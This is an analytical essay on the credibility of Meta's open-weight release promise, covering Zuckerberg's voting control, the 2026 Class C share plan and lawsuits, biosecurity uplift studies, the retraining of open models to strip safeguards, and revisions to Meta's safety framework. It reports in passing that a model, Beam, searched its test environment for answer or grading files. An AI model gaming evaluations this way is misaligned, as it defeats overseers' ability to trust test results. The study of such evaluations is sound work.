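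An escape clause that requires only a payment works poorly for open weights. Suppose the founder can override the promise by paying $2 billion, and new evidence cuts the expected harm from $100 billion to $1 billion. He stands to gain $4 billion from release, so he pays and publishes, and the clause has worked as it should. Now suppose the expected harm stays at $100 billion, but a business opportunity raises his gain to $10 billion. He still pays and publishes. He will do so whenever he wants to release the model badly enough, whether because it has turned out to be safe or because it has become more profitable. To separate those cases, the clause must also require someone else to confirm that the danger has fallen before he can use it.

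## What a controlling founder can undo

Meta's directors are the obvious people to confirm that a danger has decreased, but Zuckerberg chooses them. He is a controlling founder, meaning he holds a majority of the company's votes while owning a much smaller share of its value. He can make some decisions alone, others need the board's approval, and a court can stop a few of them.

### Where the votes come from

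Meta has a dual-class share structure. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) puts his stake at about 13.4 per cent of the company and his voting power at about 60.6 per cent. If Meta had only 100 shares, his 13.4 would carry 134 votes and everyone else's 86.6 would carry 86.6, so he would cast 134 of the 220.6 votes.

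He can't sell that power to an outsider, because a Class B share turns into a Class A share when he sells it. Each sale reduces his share of the vote, and so does each new Class A share that Meta issues to pay staff or buy another company. On the same arithmetic, he would keep his majority until his stake fell to about 9.1 per cent, so he could sell nearly a third of his shares first. Meta's share buybacks helped to raise his voting power from 53.7 per cent in 2013, Gerut reported, but Meta has bought none for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI.

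A majority of the votes elects every director. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) provide for one-year terms as long as the Class B shares hold a majority. Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, lets a majority remove directors with one-year terms at any time without giving a reason. It also lets shareholders with enough votes act by written consent, without a meeting, so in principle Zuckerberg could replace the whole board in a day.

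Other shareholders can object to Zuckerberg's decisions but can't outvote him. Meta has warned investors in its annual report that concentrated voting control will "limit or preclude your ability to influence corporate matters", as quoted in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. At one recent annual meeting, a proposal on the dual-class structure received 26.5 per cent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast his 60-odd per cent against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour.

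A shareholder resolution may still do some good even if it is defeated. SHARE, a Canadian group that helps institutional investors press companies for reform, reported that a majority of Meta's independent shareholders backed its 2024 resolution. The group complained that the board otherwise discusses only what Zuckerberg, as chairman, chooses. By February 2025, Meta's guidelines let the lead independent director, who heads the directors from outside management, put items on the agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement.

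### Alone, with a board, or past a court

Delaware law gives the management of a company to its board, so Zuckerberg can't order or forbid a model's release by voting his shares. He makes such decisions as chief executive, under authority that the board delegates to him. Only the board can appoint a chief executive, and it could legally dismiss him at any time. He could then use his votes to replace the directors, and the new board could reappoint him.

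As chief executive, Zuckerberg can do a great deal alone, including changing the position he stated on a podcast. The February 2025 guidelines don't reserve decisions about releasing models to the board. Directors review "significant transactions", but it isn't clear that releasing model weights for free counts as one.

Other changes need a majority of directors. They can set up or disband committees, and they can amend the guidelines, or waive them in exceptional circumstances, as long as they disclose the amendment or waiver. If Meta gives the independent directors their promised say over release criteria by an ordinary board resolution, a later board could withdraw it the same way. To change the charter, the company's founding legal document, the board must first recommend the change, and shareholders with a majority of the votes must then approve it.

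Neither Zuckerberg's job nor his votes let him overrule a court or a regulator. Directors have fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders to inform themselves, act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. A controlling shareholder owes similar duties when he uses his control to get a deal for himself. Since 2025, Delaware law has protected most such deals from challenge if a committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith or the other shareholders vote for them.

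### The October 2026 recapitalisation

Zuckerberg's latest change to Meta's share structure shows how these powers work together. In 2026 Meta wanted outside money for AI, and Californians were about to vote on a wealth tax that could cost him billions. He had also pledged Meta stock to his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Selling or issuing ordinary shares for any of these purposes would have reduced his voting power, so he sought a new class of non-voting shares, Class C.

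Three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, formed a special committee to negotiate with Zuckerberg. According to a shareholder complaint described in Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, he asked in August for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. He could eventually have sold these non-voting shares, about 95 per cent of his economic interest, without losing any votes. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a dividend that Meta would pay only if the tax passed. At one point its members discussed resigning.

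They settled on one Class C share for each existing share, and on 19 October the board approved the plan on the committee's unanimous recommendation. The next day, seven of Zuckerberg's holding entities approved the new charter by written consent. They owned 315,826,951 Class B shares, which gave them about 56.1 per cent of the votes, enough to approve the charter even if every other shareholder had opposed it. In its *Information Statement* (2026), Meta told the other shareholders that no meeting would take place and asked them not to send in proxy votes. The charter was to take effect on 19 January 2027.

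In return, Zuckerberg signed a Founder Alignment Agreement with Meta that restricts how he can sell his new Class C shares, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). He may freely sell 20 per cent of them. The other 80 per cent are "stapled" to his voting shares, so for each one he sells, he must generally also sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote Class B share into a one-vote share. If he does neither, the matching number of Class B shares convert automatically and irrevocably, though he has five trading days to correct an honest mistake.

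In each quarter that Zuckerberg works full-time as an executive or as executive chair, 2.5 per cent of his original Class C shares become free to sell. All of them are released after 32 such quarters, or eight years. The table shows the effect on his position, assuming that all classes trade at the same price and that Meta issues no other shares.

| Situation | Share of Meta's value | Share of votes |
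|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| Without Class C, after selling $12 billion of stock | 12.7% | about 59% |
| Without Class C, after selling a third of his shares | 8.9% | just under 50% |
| With Class C, after selling the first 20% of it | 12.1% | 60.6% |
| With Class C, after eight years and selling all of it | 6.7% | 60.6% |

*Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) gives the possible $12 billion tax bill in the second row. Paying it with ordinary shares would barely have reduced Zuckerberg's voting majority. Gerut reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling new shares before he lost control, so its need for capital was not an immediate threat either. His charitable pledges might eventually have ended his majority. Still, he spent months in an increasingly bitter negotiation to protect a margin that he might not have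 needed for years, which suggests that he values control very highly.

If Zuckerberg sold all his Class C shares, his stake in Meta's gains and losses would halve. He would profit less from releasing a dangerous model but also lose less if the release ruined the company, so it isn't clear whether his financial incentive to release it would rise or fall. Motives that have little to do with money, such as winning the AI race or proving that openness works, would matter relatively more.

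### What the courts have done

Shareholders sued on 27 October. They accused Zuckerberg of bullying the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any issue of new voting shares, and they said its members weren't independent of him. Xu, for example, is a personal friend of Zuckerberg, though he had disclosed the friendship and said it wouldn't affect his judgement. Meta replied that the committee consisted entirely of independent directors and that the whole board had approved the plan. Both accounts have some merit. The committee negotiated a far smaller dividend than Zuckerberg had asked for, and won the staples. But he could remove its members, and the main purpose of the plan they were negotiating was to preserve his control.

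On 4 November the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, refused Meta's request for a full trial before the charter took effect. It set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan in the meantime, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. The court had already blocked a restructuring designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, but let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

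Meta then agreed not to issue the Class C shares while the litigation continues. Scott (2026) reported in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* that the court had combined ten lawsuits into one. According to Dobler (2026) in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*, the new charter still takes effect on 19 January, and the trial follows in April 2027.

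Zuckerberg was in a similar position in 2016, when Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed giving shareholders two non-voting Class C shares for each share they held. This would have let him sell or give away two-thirds of his economic interest without losing votes. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) describes a special committee of three outside directors, much like the later one. That plan did go to a shareholder meeting, which approved it, as Griffith (2016) reported in *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg's Three-Class Share Structure*. His voting majority ensured approval, but the meeting at least let other shareholders vote no. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

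The courts have been a more effective check on Zuckerberg than votes or committees, but they had time to act. Meta announced the 2026 plan about 90 days before it was due to take effect, and a judge can stop a company from issuing new shares. Meta doesn't have to give shareholders three months' notice before it publishes a model, and a court order that arrived a day after the release would be useless. The shareholders who sued also had a clear legal interest, because the plan affected their own shares. Someone who only feared that a stranger would misuse a model would find it much harder to get a hearing under company law.

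### Does control make the promise weaker or stronger?

Hobbes argued that a promise does not bind a sovereign who can revise it. His argument fits Zuckerberg's words on the podcast quite well, but it does not fit everything Zuckerberg might promise. The Founder Alignment Agreement is a commitment device, meaning that it penalizes him for taking an option he might later want. It concerns something anyone can count, and the penalty applies without a board vote or a finding of bad faith, but no comparable agreement covers model weights.

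The agreement does have the same weakness as Schelling's house-buyer's bet, which the other party might agree to cancel. Here the other party is Meta, and a friendly board might one day agree to loosen the terms. Zuckerberg probably couldn't count on that, though, because the directors would have to answer to shareholders who have already shown that they will sue. He accepted the restriction because he wanted something the committee could withhold, and nobody has yet had that kind of leverage over him on open weights.

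The opposite view is that control makes his promise *more* credible. If the chief executive of an ordinary company withholds a model that would have been very profitable, investors can vote out the directors and find someone who will release it. An executive who made the promise sincerely may therefore lose the power to keep it. At Meta, nobody can remove Zuckerberg for being too cautious. He also can't blame investors or a committee if he releases something terrible, because everyone knows he is in charge.

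The point about investors is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example, stopping the founder from publishing required a breach cost of $2 billion. If a hired chief executive were in his place, and investors would fire him for withholding the model, at a cost to him of $500 million, stopping him would require a breach cost of $2.5 billion. Zuckerberg's control of the company removes the need for the extra $500 million.

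Unfortunately, Zuckerberg's control also protects him from shareholders who want him to keep the promise. If investors feared a catastrophe more than they wanted the profits, they might sack a hired chief executive for publishing the model, and that prospect would add $500 million to his breach cost. Outside shareholders can't sack Zuckerberg, whether he publishes the model or withholds it, so the decision depends on his own view of the benefits and dangers.

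Investors also might not push Meta to publish. An open model brings in no access fees and may help competitors, so investors who cared only about profit might well prefer that Meta keep its best models closed. Zuckerberg's control would then protect his freedom to release them. The argument works better for a founder resisting a lucrative sale than for one who wants to give something away.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects his ability to keep his promise, but it gives him no reason to keep it. If he broke it, knowing that he was responsible would help only if someone could punish him. Voters can remove a president, but Meta's shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, and the public has no vote at all. They can damage his reputation, which matters to him to some extent, and press legislators to act. His critics would also need inside evidence that he had known the model was dangerous.

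### Where his control runs out

Fiduciary duties limit Zuckerberg less over a model release than over a share deal, where he stands on both sides and a court will look closely. Releasing a model is normally a business decision, and courts rarely second-guess one that directors make honestly and on reasonable information. The duties also protect the company and its shareholders rather than the public, so a release that endangered millions of people would breach them mainly if it also endangered Meta. Shareholders have accused Meta's directors of poor oversight before, in a privacy case that ended in the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), with the directors denying any wrongdoing. The board has also tried to reduce such risks for executives, asking shareholders in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2024) to approve a charter amendment limiting officers' liability as far as Delaware law allows.

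Directors can also resign. The special committee's talk of resigning probably gave it some leverage, because a deal without its recommendation would have been much harder to defend in court. Resignations over a dangerous model might embarrass Zuckerberg, but outsiders could struggle to learn the reason, because the 2025 guidelines require directors to keep board discussions confidential and get approval from Meta's communications team before speaking to the media about the company.

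Zuckerberg can't force anyone to lend Meta money or buy its shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other capital projects, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, so it has to care what investors think, even if they have no votes. But investors will mostly care whether a release threatens their money, and a small chance of a disaster for other people may not move the share price much.

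Staff can also refuse to go along with a release. Zuckerberg needs scarce researchers to build his models, and they can work for a rival. But a few people with access can publish finished weights, so a walkout would hurt Meta's next model more than it would delay this one. The threat might work if researchers made it early and in large numbers. Researchers could also use it to push for release, because some joined Meta precisely because it shares its research. And the Class C shares would make it easier for Zuckerberg to replace those who left. He could use the shares to recruit AI stars without diluting his own control, as Hoffman (2026) noted in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*.

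Zuckerberg made the promise personally, and he won't run Meta forever. If he died or became incapacitated, the lead independent director would serve as interim chair and the board would choose a new chief executive, who would have made no promise about open weights. The seven entities that approved the new charter are companies, which can outlive the person who controls them, so whoever took them over could perhaps also take over his voting majority, depending on when the charter converts Class B shares into ordinary ones.

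If the Class B shares' voting power fell below half, directors would, under the guidelines, be split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no shareholder could replace most of them at a single annual meeting. A director who refused to approve a release could then expect to keep his seat for a while. The Class C plan makes this change less likely, because Meta could raise money, and Zuckerberg could sell much of his stake, without bringing his votes any closer to 50 per cent.

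## Who can tell when a model is too dangerous to release

Zuckerberg's promise binds him only if somebody can establish that a model is dangerous, and that takes testing. Even a director with a secure seat would need such evidence to justify refusing a release, and so would a judge or a critic who accused Zuckerberg of breaking his word. Most of the examples in this section concern biological weapons because much of the public evidence does.

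### How developers test for danger

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has written several about practical laboratory work. Each of the 100 questions in its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test lists several statements, and a model scores only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. A score of 31 per cent beats the median expert answering questions from their own field. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for thirteen open models, including the company's new model, Beam. All of them beat the median expert, scoring between 48 and 61 per cent.

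Benchmarks used to be a good way to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist probably couldn't help a novice much. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that this reasoning stopped working once models overtook the experts. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that can explain a failed experiment perfectly on paper may still be unable to help a beginner complete a real one.

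In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, questioning the model for hours, looking for ways around its refusals and judging whether its answers would help a real plot. An expert can catch an answer that sounds right but would fail in practice. However, the result is an informed opinion, and the developer often can't publish the details without helping an attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic version, with 527 red teams in three groups and 67 experts who marked the work blind. Overall, AI's help fell below the chosen danger threshold, but it was slightly above the threshold for radiological weapons. Biology caused the least concern.

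Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without AI. Two that appeared in February 2026 tested models of the same generation and got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

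In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

Both results can be right, since only one of the studies tested practical laboratory work, while the other tested answers. People in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, whether or not they had AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, and adds that uplift depends on who gets the help. A lone novice may still lack the skill to carry out the instructions, while an organised group can pool its skills. A state gains less in proportion but may do far more with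 it. So a model doesn't have a single amount of uplift that a promise could refer to.

Even the laboratory trial supports two readings. A company eager to release its model could accurately report that AI made no significant difference to completion, while a cautious one could accurately report that more of the people with AI got through 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and that their pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Somebody has to decide how much uplift is too much, which is a judgment that statistics can't settle. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Whether the limit should be 1.5, 2.5 or 5 depends on how much risk people will accept.

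Small trials can miss a dangerous model. Reflection AI gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to plan, on paper, the recreation of a historic pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. The company acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical significance, but concluded that neither model gives novices material help. It would be alarming if a model enabled one novice in ten to write a workable plan, yet there would be a 35 per cent chance that nobody in a group of ten would manage it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it couldn't show how much either model added to an ordinary internet search.

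Large trials are better but slow. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found a problem, but METR adds that this doesn't work for a release that nobody can reverse.

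### Why open weights need a stricter test

Pre-mitigation risk is the danger a model poses before its developer applies any safeguards, and residual risk is the danger that remains afterwards. Safeguards can make residual risk much lower on a hosted model, but they may reduce it only slightly on an open one, because users can retrain the model and the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access. A developer who reports only how often an open model refuses harmful requests has therefore mostly measured a safeguard that an attacker can remove.

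*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to make safeguards survive retraining and how to trace altered copies.

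*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one. It calls for developers to assess the most that a skilled, well-funded team could get out of the weights. This applies even if the main worry is novices, because one such team can do the difficult work and publish the altered model for everyone else. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so the stricter standard isn't just an attempt by closed labs to restrict their rivals.

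OpenAI tried to measure that worst case before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They retrained copies of the model to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at biology or hacking. The retrained copies refused almost nothing and kept their general ability. In biology, the retrained model scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 model on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. Retraining hardly helped with hacking, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

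This test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it still depends on judgement. The comparison with o3 reassures only those who accept OpenAI's earlier finding that o3 was below its danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that more varied training data or better tools might have drawn out more ability, so a real attacker could do better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open model whose developer is known to have reported such retraining tests before release.

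A more durable safeguard may be to stop the model learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on texts related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and none of the defences withstood the strongest attacks tested.

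These models had 6.9 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest Llama 3, so it isn't clear how well filtering training data works on a frontier model. OpenAI had cut back some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best on whole fields of knowledge and less well on narrow topics. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also a problem because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta would look at what it could not mitigate, but few mitigations last once a model's weights are open.

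### When similar models are already open

A developer whose model does badly on these tests can still argue for releasing it. The argument turns on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. It runs like this:

1. A developer should judge a release by the difference it makes, and not by everything that people could do with the model.
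2. Models of about the same ability are already open, and nobody can recall them.
3. People who want to do harm could use those models instead, with about as much success.
4. So one more release adds little risk, and if it has real benefits the developer should go ahead.

The first premise is hard to reject entirely, since few people would blame a publisher for printing facts that are in every library. The third is weaker, because similar test scores don't guarantee that two models are equally useful to an attacker. Beam scored highest of the thirteen models on the pathogen test, but four others were within one percentage point. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models. That rating is fair on scores alone. But the company also advertises Beam as needing three to four times less computing power than many models of its class,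 and a model that is cheaper to run is easier for everyone to use, including attackers.

The more serious problem is that each developer can justify a release by citing the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Once it does, the more careful company has less reason to hold back. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and other open models. In 2026 Reflection AI compared Beam with a group that included gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Each comparison was reasonable, but a chain of such comparisons isn't tied to any fixed level of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, calls the result "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns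 that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at 0.1 per cent. Each developer follows a marginal rule and releases a model if it adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the risk from models already open. Three companies release models in turn, and each model adds 0.4 points. The last column instead applies a fixed rule, which allows a total increase of 1 point above the starting level.

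| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Total added since the start | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.2 points | Pass | Fail |

The risk is now thirteen times what it was, yet no company has broken its own rule. If the third company had released the same model first, it would have added 1.2 points to the risk and failed the marginal test too. The model passed only because competitors had already released slightly weaker ones. A single company could do this alone by releasing models in small steps and counting its own previous model among those already open.

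A receding line also makes a founder harder to deter. In the earlier example, a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, and the founder gains $4 billion from release and bears 2 per cent of the harm. If he is the first to release the third model, he adds $120 billion of expected harm in a year. His share is $2.4 billion, so a breach cost of $1.6 billion will stop him. If he is the last, he adds only $40 billion and his share is $0.8 billion, so stopping him takes a breach cost of $3.2 billion.

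Still, refusing to release a model that others already match, or soon will, may achieve very little. If a fourth company would publish an equal model a month later, the third company's refusal prevents only one month of extra risk, worth about $3.3 billion in this example. Its founder would give up $4 billion to prevent that harm, so refusing would be a net loss even if he counted everyone's losses as his own. Researchers who need to look inside a model, and hospitals that must keep patient data on their own machines, would also lose any advantages the withheld model had over other open models.

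The strength of this reply depends on how soon someone else would release an equivalent model. On these figures, refusing to release is worthwhile for that public-spirited founder if it delays an equivalent release by more than about five weeks. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so a company that opened a true frontier model might give attackers access to it most of a year early. The reply therefore works better for a company in the middle of the field than for one at the front, where Meta is trying to be. It also assumes that rivals' plans are fixed, although rivals would have no comparable release to cite as a precedent if the leader held back.

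Some developers have tried to limit risk creep. The Frontier Model Forum reported that, as of June 2025, OpenAI could relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic compared its models' risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other models, did not already allow.

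Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives whoever is judging the model some evidence from real use before the weights are published, which can't be undone.

### Three possible judges

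The judge could be the company itself, an auditor it hires or a government institute.

| Judge | What it can see | Who can dismiss it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety staff | The weights, the training data and every internal test | Management, and ultimately the chief executive | Towards release |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract provides | The company, by ending the contract or not renewing it | Towards keeping the client |
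| A government institute | Whatever the company hands over or the law compels, plus secret intelligence about attackers | Its own government | Towards that government's policy |

The company that develops a model knows the most about it. Reflection AI's staff, for example, read through Beam's test runs and noticed it searching for files that might contain answers or grading rules, though it found nothing useful. An outsider who received only the scores would not have known this. But the company also gains the most from a release. At OpenAI, an internal group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the danger threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found it unclear who at Meta had the authority to decide.

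A company that decides whether its own models are too dangerous to release can also change the criteria. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of developers' safety frameworks. In one case, a developer replaced a rule against releasing a high-risk model with one that allowed deployment once safeguards had reduced the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

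An auditor can be more independent if it has enough access to the model. Tse and colleagues argue that auditing an open model requires full access to its weights and internal workings, since attackers will have the same. An auditor who could only chat with the model would miss what attackers could do with the weights. Reflection AI brought in outside firms to test Beam's hacking ability and resistance to manipulation, but decided the model's final rating itself. The company also chooses the auditor and can pick a more lenient one next time. A contract lasting several years, with a duty to publish the findings, would reduce the company's influence over the auditor, and so would a law requiring the audit.

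The great advantage of a government institute is that Zuckerberg can't fire its staff. But he can refuse to give them access to the model where cooperation is voluntary, and politicians can change the institute's purpose. Özcan and colleagues report that in January 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting for AI developers, and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the next month. A government might also judge leniently if it wants its country's open models to spread abroad.

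Once a model's weights are released, thousands of independent researchers can examine them without permission. This benefit of openness may improve decisions about the next model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the current one.

Whoever judges will also need a rule for doubtful cases, which on present evidence may be most of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated stricter safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Zuckerberg's 2024 promise, by contrast, gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, so if test results are ambiguous, he can treat the model as safe and release it without breaking his word.

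## Meta's published safety framework as a commitment

Zuckerberg's spoken promise leaves doubtful cases to his own judgement, but Meta also has a written policy that names the dangers, the tests and the people who decide. Meta was free to change this policy, which it published in February 2025 and rewrote in April 2026. Comparing the two versions shows what happened to the written commitment.

### From Seoul to a written policy

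Meta hadn't published a safety framework in April 2024, when Patel told Zuckerberg he wished the company had a written one. A month later, at an AI summit in Seoul, Meta and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own limit. The commitments were voluntary, and companies couldn't be fined for ignoring them.

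Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, and cited the Seoul commitments in the introduction. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. For each outcome, its staff write one or more threat scenarios describing how particular people could use a model to cause it. In one of the 2025 scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network, from start to finish, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta then tests whether its model has the abilities the scenario requires.

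Version 1.1, the 2025 text, had three levels of risk. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. A high-risk model would give people significant uplift towards a scenario but not enable them to carry it out. Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. Meta could release a moderate-risk model. An unnamed "leadership team" made the decision.

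The framework improved on the podcast statement. It specified what Meta would do in response to a particular kind of danger, in a published document that anyone could quote back to the company.

The headings were firmer than the procedures under them, though. If a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would pause development, look for mitigations, and check whether other obstacles still stood between an attacker and the catastrophe. If it found such obstacles, it would add new scenarios to the framework and test the model again, which might lower its risk level. Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations. "Stop" therefore meant pausing until Meta found a remedy or a reason to reclassify the model. "Do not release" was also less final than it sounded, because the only measure listed under it was to reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta could release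 moderate-risk models.

### What changed in April 2026

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has a change log dated 7 April 2026. Some revisions tighten the promise and others loosen it.

| Clause | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Also those as advanced as any model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and those that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Tighter |
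| Action at critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Action at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Somewhat looser |
| Test for high risk | "Significant uplift" towards a scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Little change |
| Test for critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario | The same for deployment, but a substantial contribution is enough if it comes from continued development | Tighter |
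| Baseline for "net new" harm | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Dangers | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control as well | Tighter |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer, but narrower |
| Public report | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report on each frontier release | Tighter |

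Version 2 still implies a duty to stop, so in one respect it is less of a retreat than its new headings suggest. Meta may deploy a high-risk or critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated enough mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate or lower. If the mitigations fail, Meta may not proceed. Version 1.1 already left room for deployment after mitigation, and version 2 mostly makes that option explicit.

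Removing the words still makes a release harder to oppose. In 2025, a researcher who thought a model was too dangerous could point to a line that read "do not release", and a colleague who wanted to release it had to explain why the line no longer applied. Under the current heading, the model will ship, and the two argue about whether the mitigations are good enough. People under pressure to launch a product will usually find that argument easier to win.

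Meta also loosened the rules on who may handle a dangerous model. It now promises "heightened access controls" instead of limiting access to a small number of experts or a core research team. The framework is inconsistent about when Meta may continue developing a critical model. The main table allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable, while the explanation after it requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Anyone who wants to hold Meta to the stricter wording depends on Meta reading the framework the same way.

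The phrase "substantially contribute" matters less than Meta implies in its change log. Meta defines a substantial contributor as "a material factor" in an outcome, and a unique enabler as "an essential controlling factor". If a small group has a 2 per cent chance of making a weapon with books and the internet, and a 6 per cent chance with the model as well, the model triples the danger. It is surely a material factor, but it isn't essential, because the group might have succeeded without it. Meta presents the broader phrase as a new standard for both high and critical risk, but it would already have rated this model high-risk under version 1.1 for giving significant uplift. The main gain is at the critical level, which now also covers a model that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing it, for instance if somebody steals the weights.

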